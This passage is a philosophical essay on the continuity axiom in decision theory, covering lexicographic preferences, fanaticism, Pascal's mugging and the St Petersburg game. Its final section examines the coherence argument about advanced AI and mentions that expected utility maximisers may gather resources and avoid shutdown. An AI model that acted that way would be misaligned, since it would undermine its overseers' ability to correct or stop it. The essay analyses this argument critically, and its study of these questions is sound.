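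The argument about ties is much better evidence about which values people have than about whether continuity is a requirement of rationality. Someone who put survival first would almost never choose a job for its pay or a restaurant for its food, or cross a busy road for a bargain, unless that also happened to be the safest choice. People who do these things could be lexicographic agents who constantly fail to act on their values, but more likely they give survival a very large finite weight or ignore risks below some rough threshold. If they use a threshold, they may well be irrational, but that is because their preferences can run in cycles, which violates transitivity rather than continuity.

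## Can choices reveal whether an agent's preferences are discontinuous?

Someone who crosses a busy road for a bargain probably doesn't put survival above everything else. Evidence that someone does is much harder to find, because for any finite list of choices a lexicographic agent makes, some expected utility maximiser would make the same ones.

### An ordinary agent that makes the same choices

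Suppose a wheel with N equal slots decides every lottery, so that all probabilities are multiples of 1/N. A lexicographic agent has two utility scales. The first, u₁, gives each outcome a whole number, and the second, u₂, gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1. For any number M greater than N, an ordinary agent who maximises the expected value of Mu₁ + u₂ ranks all of these lotteries in the same order as the lexicographic agent.

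This holds because a lottery's expected score on u₁ is a sum of whole numbers, each multiplied by a multiple of 1/N, so the total is also a multiple of 1/N. Two lotteries that differ on u₁ therefore differ by at least 1/N. The ordinary agent multiplies this difference by M, which makes it at least M/N and therefore greater than 1. The difference on u₂ can offset at most 1, because both lotteries score between 0 and 1 on it. The ordinary agent therefore prefers the lottery with the higher score on u₁, as the lexicographic agent does. If the lotteries tie on u₁, both agents decide by u₂.

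Let N be one million and M be 1,000,001. For the person with the candy bars, death scores 0 on the first scale and survival scores 1. Two bars score 1 on the second scale, while one bar and death both score 0. The ordinary agent then gives these scores:

| Option | Ordinary agent's score | Ordinary agent | Lexicographic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bar for certain | 1,000,001 | – | – |
| Two bars, with a one-in-a-million risk of death | 1,000,000.999998 | Refuses | Refuses |
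| Two bars, with a one-in-two-million risk of death | 1,000,001.499999 | Accepts | Refuses |

The smallest risk that a wheel with a million slots can produce is one in a million, and both agents refuse it. A wheel with two million slots distinguishes them, because only the ordinary agent accepts a risk of one in two million. But another ordinary agent, with M equal to 2,000,001, would refuse that gamble too, and would accept only when the risk fell below about one in two million.

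The whole numbers just keep the arithmetic simple. In any finite list of lotteries whose first-scale scores are not all equal, there is a smallest non-zero difference d on the first scale and a largest difference D on the second. Any M above D/d will work. If the agent has more than two scales, we can combine the lowest two in this way and repeat until one scale is left.

### What a finite record can show

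So if an agent's choices fit the other three axioms (with strong independence), no finite record of them can show that the agent violates continuity. An infinite record, such as the endless series of refused risks described earlier, could show this. *Fit, Finite, and Universal Axiomatization of Theories* calls a theory finitely testable if every set of observations that falsifies it has a finite subset that also falsifies it, so continuity is not finitely testable in this sense.

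Choices can show that the axiom holds in a particular case. If someone refuses a one-in-ten risk of death for a second candy bar but accepts a one-in-ten-million risk, they satisfy continuity for two bars, one bar and death. They might still violate it elsewhere, perhaps in a way that hardly matters. For example, an investor who maximises expected money and breaks exact ties in favour of the safer option prefers a certain $50 (Y) to an even chance of $100 or nothing (Z), but takes the gamble if the chance of $100 is even slightly above half. These preferences violate continuity because Y is better than Z, but every mixture of Z and a certain $100 (X) that gives X a positive probability is better than Y. Yet the investor's choices differ from those of someone who simply maximises expected money only where that person is indifferent.

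If we could observe that an agent was exactly indifferent between two different lotteries, we could rule out hidden tie-breaking of this kind. By the theorem from Bauch described earlier, an agent that satisfies independence and faces three outcomes must maximise expected utility if it is indifferent between even one such pair. But a choice doesn't reveal indifference. Someone who takes the certain $50 may prefer it, or may have picked at random. For this reason, Ernest Adams modifies the standard theories of measurement in *Elements of a Theory of Inexact Measurement*, assuming only that we can observe when one thing is greater than another, not when two things are equal.

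Bauch's theorem also needs independence to hold for all lotteries, which no finite record of choices can establish. Bauch describes an agent that ranks lotteries lexicographically, except that it is indifferent between all lotteries that give one particular outcome a probability of exactly 1/2. This agent has all the indifferences that the theorem requires but violates the standard versions of continuity.

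One way around the imitation result is to offer infinitely many lotteries at once. Suppose a person may either keep one candy bar or name any risk of death above zero, however small, and take two bars at that risk. Someone who keeps the one bar ranks it at least as high as every gamble on the menu. No expected utility maximiser who prefers two bars to one and one to death would do this, so that single choice would reveal a violation. But in practice the menu is finite, because nobody could build a device that kills with a probability of one in 10^1000, and a sensible person would worry far more about a fault in the device than about the risk they had named.

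### What measurement theorists have proved

The same difficulty arises in measuring length. Luce and Narens's *Intrinsic Archimedeanness and the Continuum* reports that ancient mathematicians used the Archimedean axiom to exclude infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. To refute the axiom for a collection of rods, one would have to show that no number of copies of one rod, laid end to end, reached the length of another, so one would have to keep laying copies forever. To verify it, one would have to check every pair of rods. Narens's *Measurement Without Archimedean Axioms* (1974) concludes that nobody can verify such axioms empirically except in the most trivial cases.

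Narens also proved that the other axioms of measurement do not imply the Archimedean one. The theorem covers axioms in a first-order language, which here can refer to all rods, to some rod, or to three copies of a rod, but not to "some number of copies". Such axioms imply the Archimedean axiom only if they also put a fixed limit on how many copies are ever needed. Without a fixed limit, the axioms are consistent with every finite part of the endless list "b is longer than one copy of a", "b is longer than two copies of a" and so on. By the compactness theorem, a basic result in logic, they are then consistent with the whole list. So the axioms allow a collection in which one rod is infinitely longer than another.

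Narens then showed how to measure such rods with number systems that include infinitely small numbers. A later paper, *Faithful representation, physical extensive measurement theory and archimedean axioms*, concludes that there is no physical basis for assuming an Archimedean axiom.

Even if no finite set of observations can refute an axiom on its own, it may still have consequences when combined with others. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives an example in which someone ranks options with three attributes. An observer finds the following about options that are good, neutral or bad on the first two attributes and equal on the third:

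- Bad on the first and neutral on the second is level with neutral on the first and bad on the second.
- Good on the first and bad on the second is level with bad on the first and good on the second.
- Good on the first and neutral on the second is better than neutral on the first and good on the second.

No method of scoring each attribute and adding up the scores fits these observations. The first two give two equations, and if we add them and cancel what appears on both sides, the options in the third must tie. But according to a theorem that goes back to Gérard Debreu, such a method exists if preferences over options with at least three relevant attributes are complete, transitive and continuous (in the topological sense), and if attributes on which two options agree don't affect how those options rank. The observations are therefore inconsistent with these four axioms taken together,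 although Wakker shows that they violate none of them individually.

Topological continuity therefore has empirical content when combined with other axioms, and Wakker finds it "very bothersome" that nobody usually knows exactly what this content is. He credits Ernest Adams, Robert Fagot and Richard Robinson (1970) with identifying the Archimedean axiom as a part of continuity that has no empirical content in this setting. Köbberling and Wakker (2003), in *Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility*, agree that the axiom only excludes infinitely large and small numbers and does not affect how we interpret finite data. Both papers cite Narens's 1985 book for an exception. Wakker describes it as a case where an Archimedean axiom does add empirical meaning, while Köbberling and Wakker write that the addition is only infinitesimal. Continuity's empirical content seems to come mainly from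 solvability, which requires exact matches to exist. Ghosh and colleagues quote Luce and Narens, who admitted in 1983 that they had been wrong to think weakening solvability was "largely a technical matter".

For lotteries, the imitation result answers Wakker's worry, provided that independence holds in its strong form. The ordinary agent that copies a lexicographic one satisfies all four axioms, so the record of choices is consistent with the axioms together as well as separately. With weaker forms of independence, continuity does have empirical content. Armstrong's would-be boxing champion, for example, is indifferent between a 1 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of the title but prefers either to no chance. He satisfies the weak independence condition in Herstein and Milnor's theorem, and his ranking of these three lotteries is consistent with mixture continuity. Yet no expected utility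 maximiser would rank them as he does, so his ranking is enough to refute the theorem's axioms taken together.

### When probabilities or preferences are imprecise

All of this assumes that the agent can distinguish the lotteries on offer. In Fishburn's penny example, an execution follows only if every flip lands heads. At thirty flips the stated risk is about one in a billion, but anyone who received this offer would probably think there was a greater chance that the coin was crooked. Their answer would then reveal how they rank the gamble at their own estimate of the risk, so adding flips would not test their preferences about ever-smaller risks.

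Suppose an agent can distinguish probabilities only to the nearest one in a million, and has preferences only between lotteries it can tell apart. The lexicographic agent and its ordinary copy agree about all these lotteries, so we could extend the agent's preferences to finer lotteries to match either one. There may be no fact about which extension is correct. If the agent refuses every risk of death that it can distinguish from zero, it doesn't satisfy the axiom as usually written, because none of the risky lotteries it recognises is better than one candy bar. It also doesn't violate the axiom reworded as a prohibition, because it hasn't ranked one bar above the finer lotteries.

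Continuity would be testable if it required the agent to accept some risk large enough to notice. Uyanik and Khan mention a referee who wanted their paper to make clear that continuity should convey something "at the perceptible level". But this requirement would be too strong as a norm, because it would make an expected utility maximiser irrational if she accepts the risk only when its probability is below one in 10^30.

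An agent who puts survival first may also be unable to say which of two jobs is better when the probabilities are imprecise. The evidence might show only that job A carries a risk of death between one and three in a million, and job B a risk between two and four in a million. Letting pay decide whenever the ranges overlap would lead to the same kind of cycle as the employer's rule about IQ scores. The continuity axiom doesn't determine how to compare such jobs, because it concerns lotteries with known probabilities.

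Preferences can also be vague when the probabilities are exact. This vagueness is about how much one thing matters compared with another, not about where satisfactory lives begin. Suppose the person with the candy bars is sure that M, the weight they give to survival, is above one million, but has no view about how far above. We can represent them with every utility function Mu₁ + u₂ in which M is more than a million, and count a preference as definite when it holds on all of these functions. The person then definitely refuses a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for the second bar. At one in a billion, the functions give different rankings, so the person has no definite preference. There is no risk that they definitely accept, because for any risk, M is large enough in some of the functions that refusing has higher expected utility. Yet on each function, accepting has higher expected utility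 if the risk is small enough.

Adding the lexicographic ranking to this collection changes none of the person's definite preferences. If every function with M above a million favours lottery A over lottery B, then A must either score higher on survival, or tie on survival and score higher on candy, so the lexicographic ranking favours A too. Even a complete list of the person's infinitely many definite preferences would not show whether the lexicographic ranking belongs in the collection.

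This is a good reply to anyone who insists that the person must either have a cut-off or violate continuity. It also means that reluctance to name any acceptable risk is poor evidence of discontinuous preferences, since someone whose preferences are vague in this way would be just as reluctant.

### Harmless to assume, hard to condemn

If no finite record of choices can refute continuity, assuming it is harmless for describing choices that people have already made, at least when the other axioms hold. Kenneth Arrow, in a passage that Wakker quotes, called monotone continuity a "harmless simplification". The assumption is less clearly harmless for prediction. An economist who has watched someone refuse every risk down to one in a million has learned only a lower bound on M. Whether the model predicts that this person would accept a risk of one in ten million depends on which M above that bound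 the economist picks, and the data don't determine that choice. The assumption is not harmless as advice, because following it would require someone who wants to refuse every risk to accept some.

The same result makes it hard to say what a lexicographic agent does wrong, if an ordinary agent that makes the same choices does nothing irrational. This is the general reason Gustafsson's near money pumps have to rely on an infinite series of cases. By contrast, three choices can reveal a cycle, which violates transitivity, and two can reveal a violation of independence. No expected utility maximiser with strict preferences would make those choices.

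Whether an agent could still have a fault that never shows in its behaviour depends partly on what preferences are. Some economists treat a preference as just a pattern in an agent's choices. If only actual choices count, a finite agent's preferences are neither continuous nor discontinuous, so a norm of continuity doesn't apply to them. If we include the choices the agent would make in other circumstances, the lexicographic agent differs from each of its copies, and the violation consists of infinitely many dispositions to refuse risks. A person is unlikely to have a settled disposition for every risk, however small, because nobody can grasp the difference between one in 10^30 and one in 10^31.

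If preferences are instead judgements that explain choices, a person can have discontinuous preferences without considering each lottery separately, because the judgement that no candy bar is worth any risk of death applies to all of them. Asking for the person's reasons would give us evidence of this judgement but not proof, since many people who would say this also accept small risks of death for minor benefits, such as when they cross a busy road.

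Violating continuity could be a fault even though no finite set of choices would reveal it, because a norm on judgements doesn't need to make an observable difference. Someone who holds contradictory beliefs about a distant galaxy has made a mistake, even if the beliefs never affect anything they do. The mistake is that the beliefs can't all be true, which we can explain without mentioning behaviour. A defender of continuity needs a similar explanation of what is wrong with violating it. Inconsistency is not an obvious candidate, since a list of utility scales can represent all of a lexicographic agent's preferences together.

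Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* gives an example that is harder to dismiss than the candy bars. A patient will die within weeks without surgery. The surgery will lead either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. The patient would rather live a few more weeks than die at once, but considers that difference insignificant compared with the value of a long life, and so would choose surgery at any chance of success above zero. Lehmann doesn't criticize patients who would refuse surgery if the chance of success were too low, and claims only that we can't call this patient irrational outright.

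If the chance were one in a trillion, many people would think the patient should take the remaining weeks. They may be right, but they would have to give the same advice to an expected utility maximiser whose cut-off was one in a quadrillion.

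## Does continuity protect against chasing tiny chances of enormous payoffs?

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should wager on God's existence, because they gain everything if they are right and lose nothing if they are wrong. If the reward is infinitely good and a religious life requires only finite sacrifices, it does not matter how small the chance is. Someone who reasons this way would give up any finite good for a one-in-a-trillion chance of heaven.

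Nick Bostrom raised a similar worry about ethics in 2011. He pointed out that a rule that puts the chance of infinite good first, and uses finite values only to break ties, would justify enormous finite sacrifices for the slightest increase in that chance. He called this the fanaticism problem, and Gustafsson refers to it when he calls such behaviour fanatic.

Like giving death a utility of minus infinity, giving heaven infinite utility fails because it would make a coin flip for heaven as good as heaven itself. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, credit this point to Alan Hájek and conclude that infinite value needs a finer representation. Lexicographic utility provides one, but a lexicographic agent who puts heaven first prefers any chance of it to the certainty of an ordinary good life.

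Continuity forbids chasing a payoff, however enormous, at arbitrarily small odds. Many people sympathise with someone who won't risk death for a candy bar, but far fewer would defend giving up everything for a one-in-a-trillion chance of heaven. This is probably the strongest intuitive case for the axiom.

### For each payoff, or for each probability?

Suppose an agent can have one extra year of happy life for certain, or a gamble that gives N extra years (more than one) with probability p and none otherwise. Continuity and fanaticism then have these implications:

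- Continuity: for each N, some p above zero is so small that the certain year is better.
- Fanaticism: for each p above zero, some N is so large that the gamble is better.

An agent can easily satisfy both continuity and fanaticism. With continuity, we fix the payoff and then look for a small enough probability (monotone continuity also fixes the outcome first), whereas with fanaticism we fix the probability and then look for a large enough payoff.

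One such agent has a utility equal to the number of extra years, and takes the gamble whenever pN is above 1. For comparison, consider another agent whose utility for N extra years is N/(N + 1,000), which rises with N but never reaches 1. The table shows the probability above which each agent prefers the gamble to the certain year:

| Payoff | Unbounded utility | Bounded utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | One in 1,000 | About one in 500 |
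| A million years | One in a million | One in 1,000 |
| A trillion years | One in a trillion | Just above one in 1,001 |

Both agents satisfy continuity, because every cut-off is above zero. But the unbounded agent's cut-off falls towards zero as the payoff grows, so it will accept any chance above zero if the payoff is enough years. The bounded agent never accepts a chance below one in 1,001, whatever the payoff. It avoids fanaticism because its utility has an upper limit, not because it satisfies continuity.

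Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, which grew out of informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, shows how an agent with unbounded utility can be led to chase tiny chances of enormous payoffs. In Kosonen's version, a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises him a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If ten livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, he refuses when he thinks the chance that the stranger will deliver is below one in a thousand quadrillion. The stranger can then promise more happy days. Pascal can keep refusing if the probability he assigns to delivery falls at least as fast as the promises grow, but that depends on his beliefs about strangers, and continuity does not guarantee it.

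*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) argues that anyone who is fanatical about finite payoffs will also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite one. Suppose heaven is better than any finite number of extra years of life. For any probability p, an agent with unbounded utility prefers a chance p of some finite number of years to one certain year. By independence, it prefers a chance p of heaven to a chance p of those years. So it prefers any chance of heaven to the certain year, which violates continuity.

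An expected utility maximiser who ranks heaven above every finite life must have a bounded utility function over happy years of life, because the utility of heaven is a real number that no finite life can exceed. Anyone who keeps both continuity and unbounded utility for happy years must hold that no possible outcome is better than every finite number of them.

### A gamble better than any of its prizes

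The St Petersburg game causes the same trouble even though every prize is finite. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a version in which a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds one dollar to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite. We can build a similar game with any unbounded utility function by choosing prizes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on.

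Russell and Isaacs imagine someone called Lin, who values every dollar equally and ranks gambles with finitely many prizes by their expected value. She also respects dominance, so she prefers one gamble to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. A version of the game that stops after at most n flips, and pays nothing if none lands heads, is worth n dollars to her. The full game dominates every such version, so Lin prefers it to any finite sum, even though its payout is certain to be finite.

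Lin's preferences violate continuity when X is the full game, Y is a certain dollar and Z is nothing. A one-in-a-million chance to play a game limited to two million flips is worth $2 to her, and the same chance to play the full game is worth even more. The same reasoning works for smaller probabilities if the limited game is longer, so she prefers any chance of playing the full game, however small, to the dollar. Her preferences do satisfy continuity for all lotteries with finitely many prizes.

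If utility is bounded, every lottery has a finite expected utility, so an agent who ranks all lotteries by expected utility satisfies continuity even when lotteries can have infinitely many prizes. Conversely, continuity on this wider domain, together with independence and dominance, requires bounded utility and so rules out fanaticism. Russell and Isaacs find an argument of this kind in Joyce's work from 1999. They reject its premise that rationality requires the Archimedean axiom, which they think people assume only for mathematical convenience.

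*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps unbounded values by using a number system with infinite numbers of different sizes. A one-half chance of playing the St Petersburg game is then worth half as much as playing it, and any ordinary chance of a sufficiently large infinite payoff is better than the game. According to the paper, this violates continuity unless the axiom allows infinitely small probabilities.

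Russell and Isaacs argue that the game has no satisfactory value in any number system. An outcome with that value would have to be better than every finite sum, and so better than every possible prize in the game. By dominance, Lin should then prefer the outcome to the game, even though the two are supposed to be equally valuable.

### How Lin loses fifty dollars

Russell and Isaacs's own argument against preferences like Lin's does not assume continuity. Lin owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. Someone across town offers to swap it for $100 and a ticket to another such game, played with a different coin. The trip costs $50. Since the tickets are equally good, Lin goes.

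On the doorstep she learns that the other ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket paid. A far-sighted Lin would stay at home, but Russell and Isaacs describe a variant in which she pays $50 to avoid learning how her own ticket turned out.

So Lin suffers a sure loss. The lexicographic agents discussed earlier can avoid sure losses in any finite decision tree, but that proof doesn't cover Lin's case because there are infinitely many things she could learn. Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to a violation of Countable Independence, which extends independence to mixtures of infinitely many lotteries. Under this principle, if each lottery in one mixture is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, and at least one is better, then the first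 mixture must be better.

Lin violates this principle. The St Petersburg game is a mixture of its prizes, and also a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself with the same probabilities. Lin prefers each copy to the corresponding prize, so Countable Independence implies that she should prefer the game to itself.

Countable Independence rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline. It therefore excludes utilities that grow without limit, but allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others. In Russell and Isaacs's example, Maggie prefers the aquarium to the park and the park to staying at home, and she considers the aquarium infinitely better than the park. She would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for a one-in-a-billion chance of going to the aquarium, even though she would stay at home if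 the gamble failed. Her preferences satisfy Countable Independence but violate continuity.

More generally, Russell and Isaacs show that complete and transitive preferences satisfy Countable Independence exactly when a list of bounded utility scales can represent them lexicographically. The list may be infinitely long, but it must have a top scale. Someone who satisfies Countable Independence can therefore put today's happiness above tomorrow's, tomorrow's above the next day's, and so on without end, but cannot rank the days in the opposite order, because that order has no top.

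These results give a reason for bounded utility scales that does not depend on continuity. But Countable Independence also rules out some preferences that seem harmless. Suppose that, for any chance, however small, Methuselah would prefer that chance of some long enough extension of his life to a guaranteed dollar. His preferences violate Countable Independence unless some finite extension is infinitely better than a dollar. Russell and Isaacs find both sides persuasive and write, "we're not sure what to think".

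### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas show that avoiding fanaticism has unwelcome consequences even for lotteries with only two prizes. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10^21 of living another 10^50,000 years, and otherwise you die that night.

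They conclude that any theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Reckless theories are fanatical about finite payoffs. Timid theories imply that for some slight reductions in probability, no finite increase in the payoff is enough to compensate. Non-transitive theories say that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first.

Continuity does not help us choose between recklessness and timidity. An expected utility maximiser is reckless if its utility has no upper bound and timid if it has one. In both cases it satisfies continuity for the devil's tickets. The bounded agent in the table would stop after six trades, with about a 99.4 per cent chance of a million years. It would then refuse to reduce that chance by another 0.1 per cent, however many years it was offered in return.

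This may be a sensible way to treat one's own lifespan, but it is harder to accept when other people's lives are at stake. Beckstead and Thomas start with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. They then change the prospect so that it has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people and a 0.1 per cent chance of saving 999. Each repetition of this change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After a thousand steps, the prospect offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves no one. A timid theory may imply that this is not better than the original prospect. It must then also imply that some step is not an improvement, even though that step very probably saves ten times as many people if anyone is saved, and at worst saves one fewer.

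Bounded utility can also make an agent's choices depend on things it cannot affect. Suppose the bounded agent applies its formula to the total number of happy lives the universe ever contains. If there are no other happy lives, it will never give up the certain creation of one life for a chance of creating many that is below one in 1,001. If a billion happy lives exist elsewhere, it will accept chances down to about one in a billion, provided the payoff is large enough. This is because the existing lives reduce the value of adding one life by a much larger factor than the value of adding a vast number. So an agent that would be cautious in an empty universe could be nearly fanatical because of lives it cannot affect.

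*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) uses this kind of dependence to argue that a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives can be better than saving one life for certain. If we reject fanaticism, we might have to find out how well people lived in ancient India before deciding what to do now. We might even have to reject the long shot before finding out, despite knowing that we would choose it whatever we learned.

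Fanatics face a version of the same problem. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that the general principles behind Wilkinson's argument and Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant lives conflict with fanaticism when applied to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. One of these principles is that if an option would not be better whatever the answer to some question, it is not better before we know the answer. Lin violates this principle because she prefers to swap tickets before learning what the other one pays, even though swapping would not be better than keeping her own whatever it pays. Restricting the principles to cases with finitely many possible values preserves the arguments for fanaticism, but anyone who accepts the restriction needs a reason why the principles should hold only in those cases.

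Some philosophers think unbounded utility is worth these complications. Zachary Goodsell's *Decision theory unbound* (2024) aims to show that unbounded utility is compatible with a desirable decision theory. His *Symmetries of Value* (2025) investigates principles for cases in which expected utility is undefined. One is that reversing the value of every outcome should reverse the ranking of lotteries. Suppose a coin flip determines whether someone receives a St Petersburg prize or has to pay one. Reversing the values leaves this gamble unchanged, so it cannot be better or worse than nothing. Principles like this can guide an agent with unbounded utility, but they do not restore continuity, since any chance of playing the ordinary St Petersburg game is still better than a dollar.

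Bounded utility also creates a problem for those who care about everyone's welfare. Kosonen shows that if the value of an outcome depends on total welfare, maximizing bounded utility can mean choosing prospects that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose 1,000 people can each have one unit of welfare for certain, or a single coin flip can determine whether each gets three units or none. If each person's prospects are as good as their expected welfare, the coin flip is better for everyone. But an agent whose utility is N/(N + 1,000), where N is total welfare, prefers the certain option, which has an expected utility of 0.5, to the coin flip, which has 0.375.

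### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the St Petersburg game, suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. According to Kosonen, Bradley Monton thinks rationality requires this, while Nicholas J. J. Smith thinks rationality only permits it. One difficulty, as with the pile of painkillers, is that dividing outcomes finely enough can make all of them improbable. Beckstead and Thomas describe a version of the rule that avoids this problem by ignoring the best and worst extremes of each lottery, except to break ties.

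These proposals prevent fanaticism, but Kosonen shows that they violate continuity. Suppose someone ignores every probability below one in a million. Let X be a lottery that gives a wonderful outcome with a probability of exactly one in a million and otherwise nothing, let Y be a certain modest good, and let Z be nothing. If the outcome is wonderful enough, they prefer X to Y. But mixing in any chance of Z lowers the probability of the wonderful outcome below one in a million, so they prefer Y to every mixture of X and Z, which violates the Archimedean version of continuity.

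They could avoid this violation by also ignoring a probability of exactly one in a million, but then they would violate mixture continuity. Let X now be the wonderful outcome itself. A gamble on X and Z is at least as good as Y at every probability of X above one in a million, but not at one in a million. The set of probabilities at which the gamble is at least as good as Y therefore lacks its lower endpoint.

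Ignoring improbable outcomes also conflicts with dominance. If a lottery's best prize is improbable enough to ignore, people who ignore such outcomes value the lottery the same when that prize is made slightly worse. They could use dominance to break the tie in favour of the original, but this again violates the Archimedean version. Suppose the lottery also has a good chance of a smaller prize. Mixing the original with a chance of getting nothing reduces the chance of the smaller prize, which they do not ignore, so they prefer the slightly worse lottery to every such mixture.

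Violating continuity exposes these agents to the Lexi-Pessimist Pump. They will pay a fixed amount to raise the probability of a wonderful outcome from just below the threshold to the threshold itself, however small the increase. Kosonen does not find this especially worrying, because the agents get a slightly better chance for their money. She also notes that an agent with unbounded utility will accept gambles arbitrarily close to a certain loss, as in Pascal's mugging, though it won't pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability.

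She is much more worried about a pump that exploits violations of independence. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and the agent prefers a 10 per cent chance of a wonderful outcome to a good outcome for certain. The agent holds a ticket with a five-in-a-million chance of the good outcome. An exploiter offers to leave the agent alone for a small fee. If the agent refuses and the ticket wins, the exploiter will offer to swap the good outcome for the 10 per cent chance.

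The agent knows that if it refuses to pay, it will accept the swap and be left with a one-in-two-million chance of the wonderful outcome. Because it ignores chances that small, it pays the fee, although it could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid this pump, including sticking to a plan, and finds none of them plausible. The agent suffers a sure loss because it violates independence, so an argument against ignoring small probabilities need not rely on continuity.

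### Boundedness, or half of continuity?

The usual complaint about fanatics is that they give up something good and almost certainly get nothing in return. This applies as much to the unbounded agent in the table as to someone who would give up everything for a chance of heaven. Since the unbounded agent satisfies continuity for ordinary lotteries, the complaint supports bounded utility more directly than it supports continuity. The bound also has to be low enough to prevent such trades, because an agent whose utility is capped at a trillion trillion times the value of a happy year will still give up the year for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough payoff.

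However, bounded utility scales do not stop Maggie from giving up the park for any chance of the aquarium, no matter how small. Someone who objects to her behaviour also needs the half of continuity that forbids such trades.

Our dislike of fanaticism may not be very reliable evidence, because people judge large numbers badly. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which people offered about the same amount to save 20,000 birds as others offered to save 2,000. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) gives intuition more weight and defends a moderate view against recent arguments for fanaticism. Lin's losses are a better reason to reject unbounded utility because they don't depend on intuitions about large numbers, but they give us no reason to reject Maggie's preferences.

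None of this supports the other half of continuity, which requires accepting a risk for the sake of an improvement if the risk is small enough. The social planner in Stefánsson's example keeps a fantastic future rather than risk an existential catastrophe for a slight improvement. The usual complaint about fanatics, that they give up a good outcome for a tiny chance of a better one, doesn't apply to this planner.

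The planner looks more like a fanatic if some risk of catastrophe already exists. Under strong independence, they would have to make any non-catastrophic sacrifice to reduce that risk by one in a trillion, though it would almost certainly achieve nothing. A mugger could exploit this by threatening a catastrophe, as long as paying seemed to make one even slightly less likely. But whether such sacrifices are irrational depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, and rejecting Pascal's wager doesn't settle that question.

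## Do arguments that advanced AI will maximise expected utility need continuity?

Some researchers use money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that a very capable system will not accept trades that guarantee it a loss, because accepting them would make it worse at pursuing its goals. If only expected utility maximisers are safe from such trades, then very capable systems will maximise expected utility, or at least act as if they do. People usually call this the coherence argument.

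The conclusion that advanced AI will maximise expected utility matters because an expected utility maximiser often has reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down, whatever its goal. A system whose goal is to make paperclips (the stock example of an arbitrary goal) will usually make more of them if it has more money and nobody switches it off.

The argument is a prediction about AI systems, so it doesn't depend on the axioms being norms of rationality. A system could keep violating a norm if doing so never made it worse off. But the argument assumes that every violation of the axioms exposes the system to a sure loss, and violations of continuity don't. As the earlier proof showed, lexicographic agents avoid sure losses in any finite series of choices that they know about in advance. Since no real-valued utility function represents these agents' preferences, the coherence argument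 fails as stated.

### A missing axiom

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version of the argument in a 2007 paper on self-improving AI systems. He aimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem by assuming only that a system has no exploitable weaknesses. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that the derivation overlooks completeness and continuity. Omohundro treated transitive preferences as if they had to rank every pair of options. For choices with known probabilities, he offered what he called a simpler variant of an argument by the economist Jerry Green, but Green was defending independence and assumed all the other axioms, including continuity.

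The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in 2015 and 2019. His 2015 version was about how heavily optimised systems would appear to humans, who may be unable to spot or exploit their remaining flaws. Continuity hardly matters to this weaker claim, because for any finite list of decisions, some expected utility maximiser would make the same choices as a lexicographic agent.

Recent presentations still include little about continuity. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, lists continuity among the four axioms. Its main reason for expecting AI agents to satisfy them is that competition selects against exploitable inconsistencies, and its only example is an agent with intransitive preferences that pays to trade its way around a cycle. This is a reason to expect transitivity, but it has no bearing on continuity.

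Levine's other reason may support continuity better. Developers mostly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward. If training favours whatever earns the highest average reward, the training objective satisfies continuity. However, as Levine notes, trained agents often don't adopt the reward as their own goal, especially in unfamiliar situations. The rewards from a finite number of training episodes would also fit a lexicographic agent and an ordinary one equally well.

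### Three ways to repair the argument

Bales (2023) gives the most detailed treatment of continuity in this debate, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. He considers AI systems with at least human-level abilities and divides the argument into three premises: that violating any of the axioms makes a system exploitable, that these AI systems will avoid exploitation, and that knowing they maximise expected utility would help us predict their behaviour. He rejects all three and thinks the first fails most straightforwardly for continuity.

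The nearest thing to an exploitability argument for continuity is Gustafsson's near money pump, which Bales calls quasi-exploitation because the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss. Defenders of the coherence argument could claim that advanced AI will avoid quasi-exploitation too, but Bales doubts this. A system that promotes wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and would then accept some fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. This wouldn't make the system easy to swindle. If someone promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether they were lying and whether spending the £100 elsewhere would give it a better chance of infinite value. This is a good reply to the worry about swindlers, but the system could still spend all its money on tiny chances of infinite value. Developers might not notice or mind if that was what they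 had asked for.

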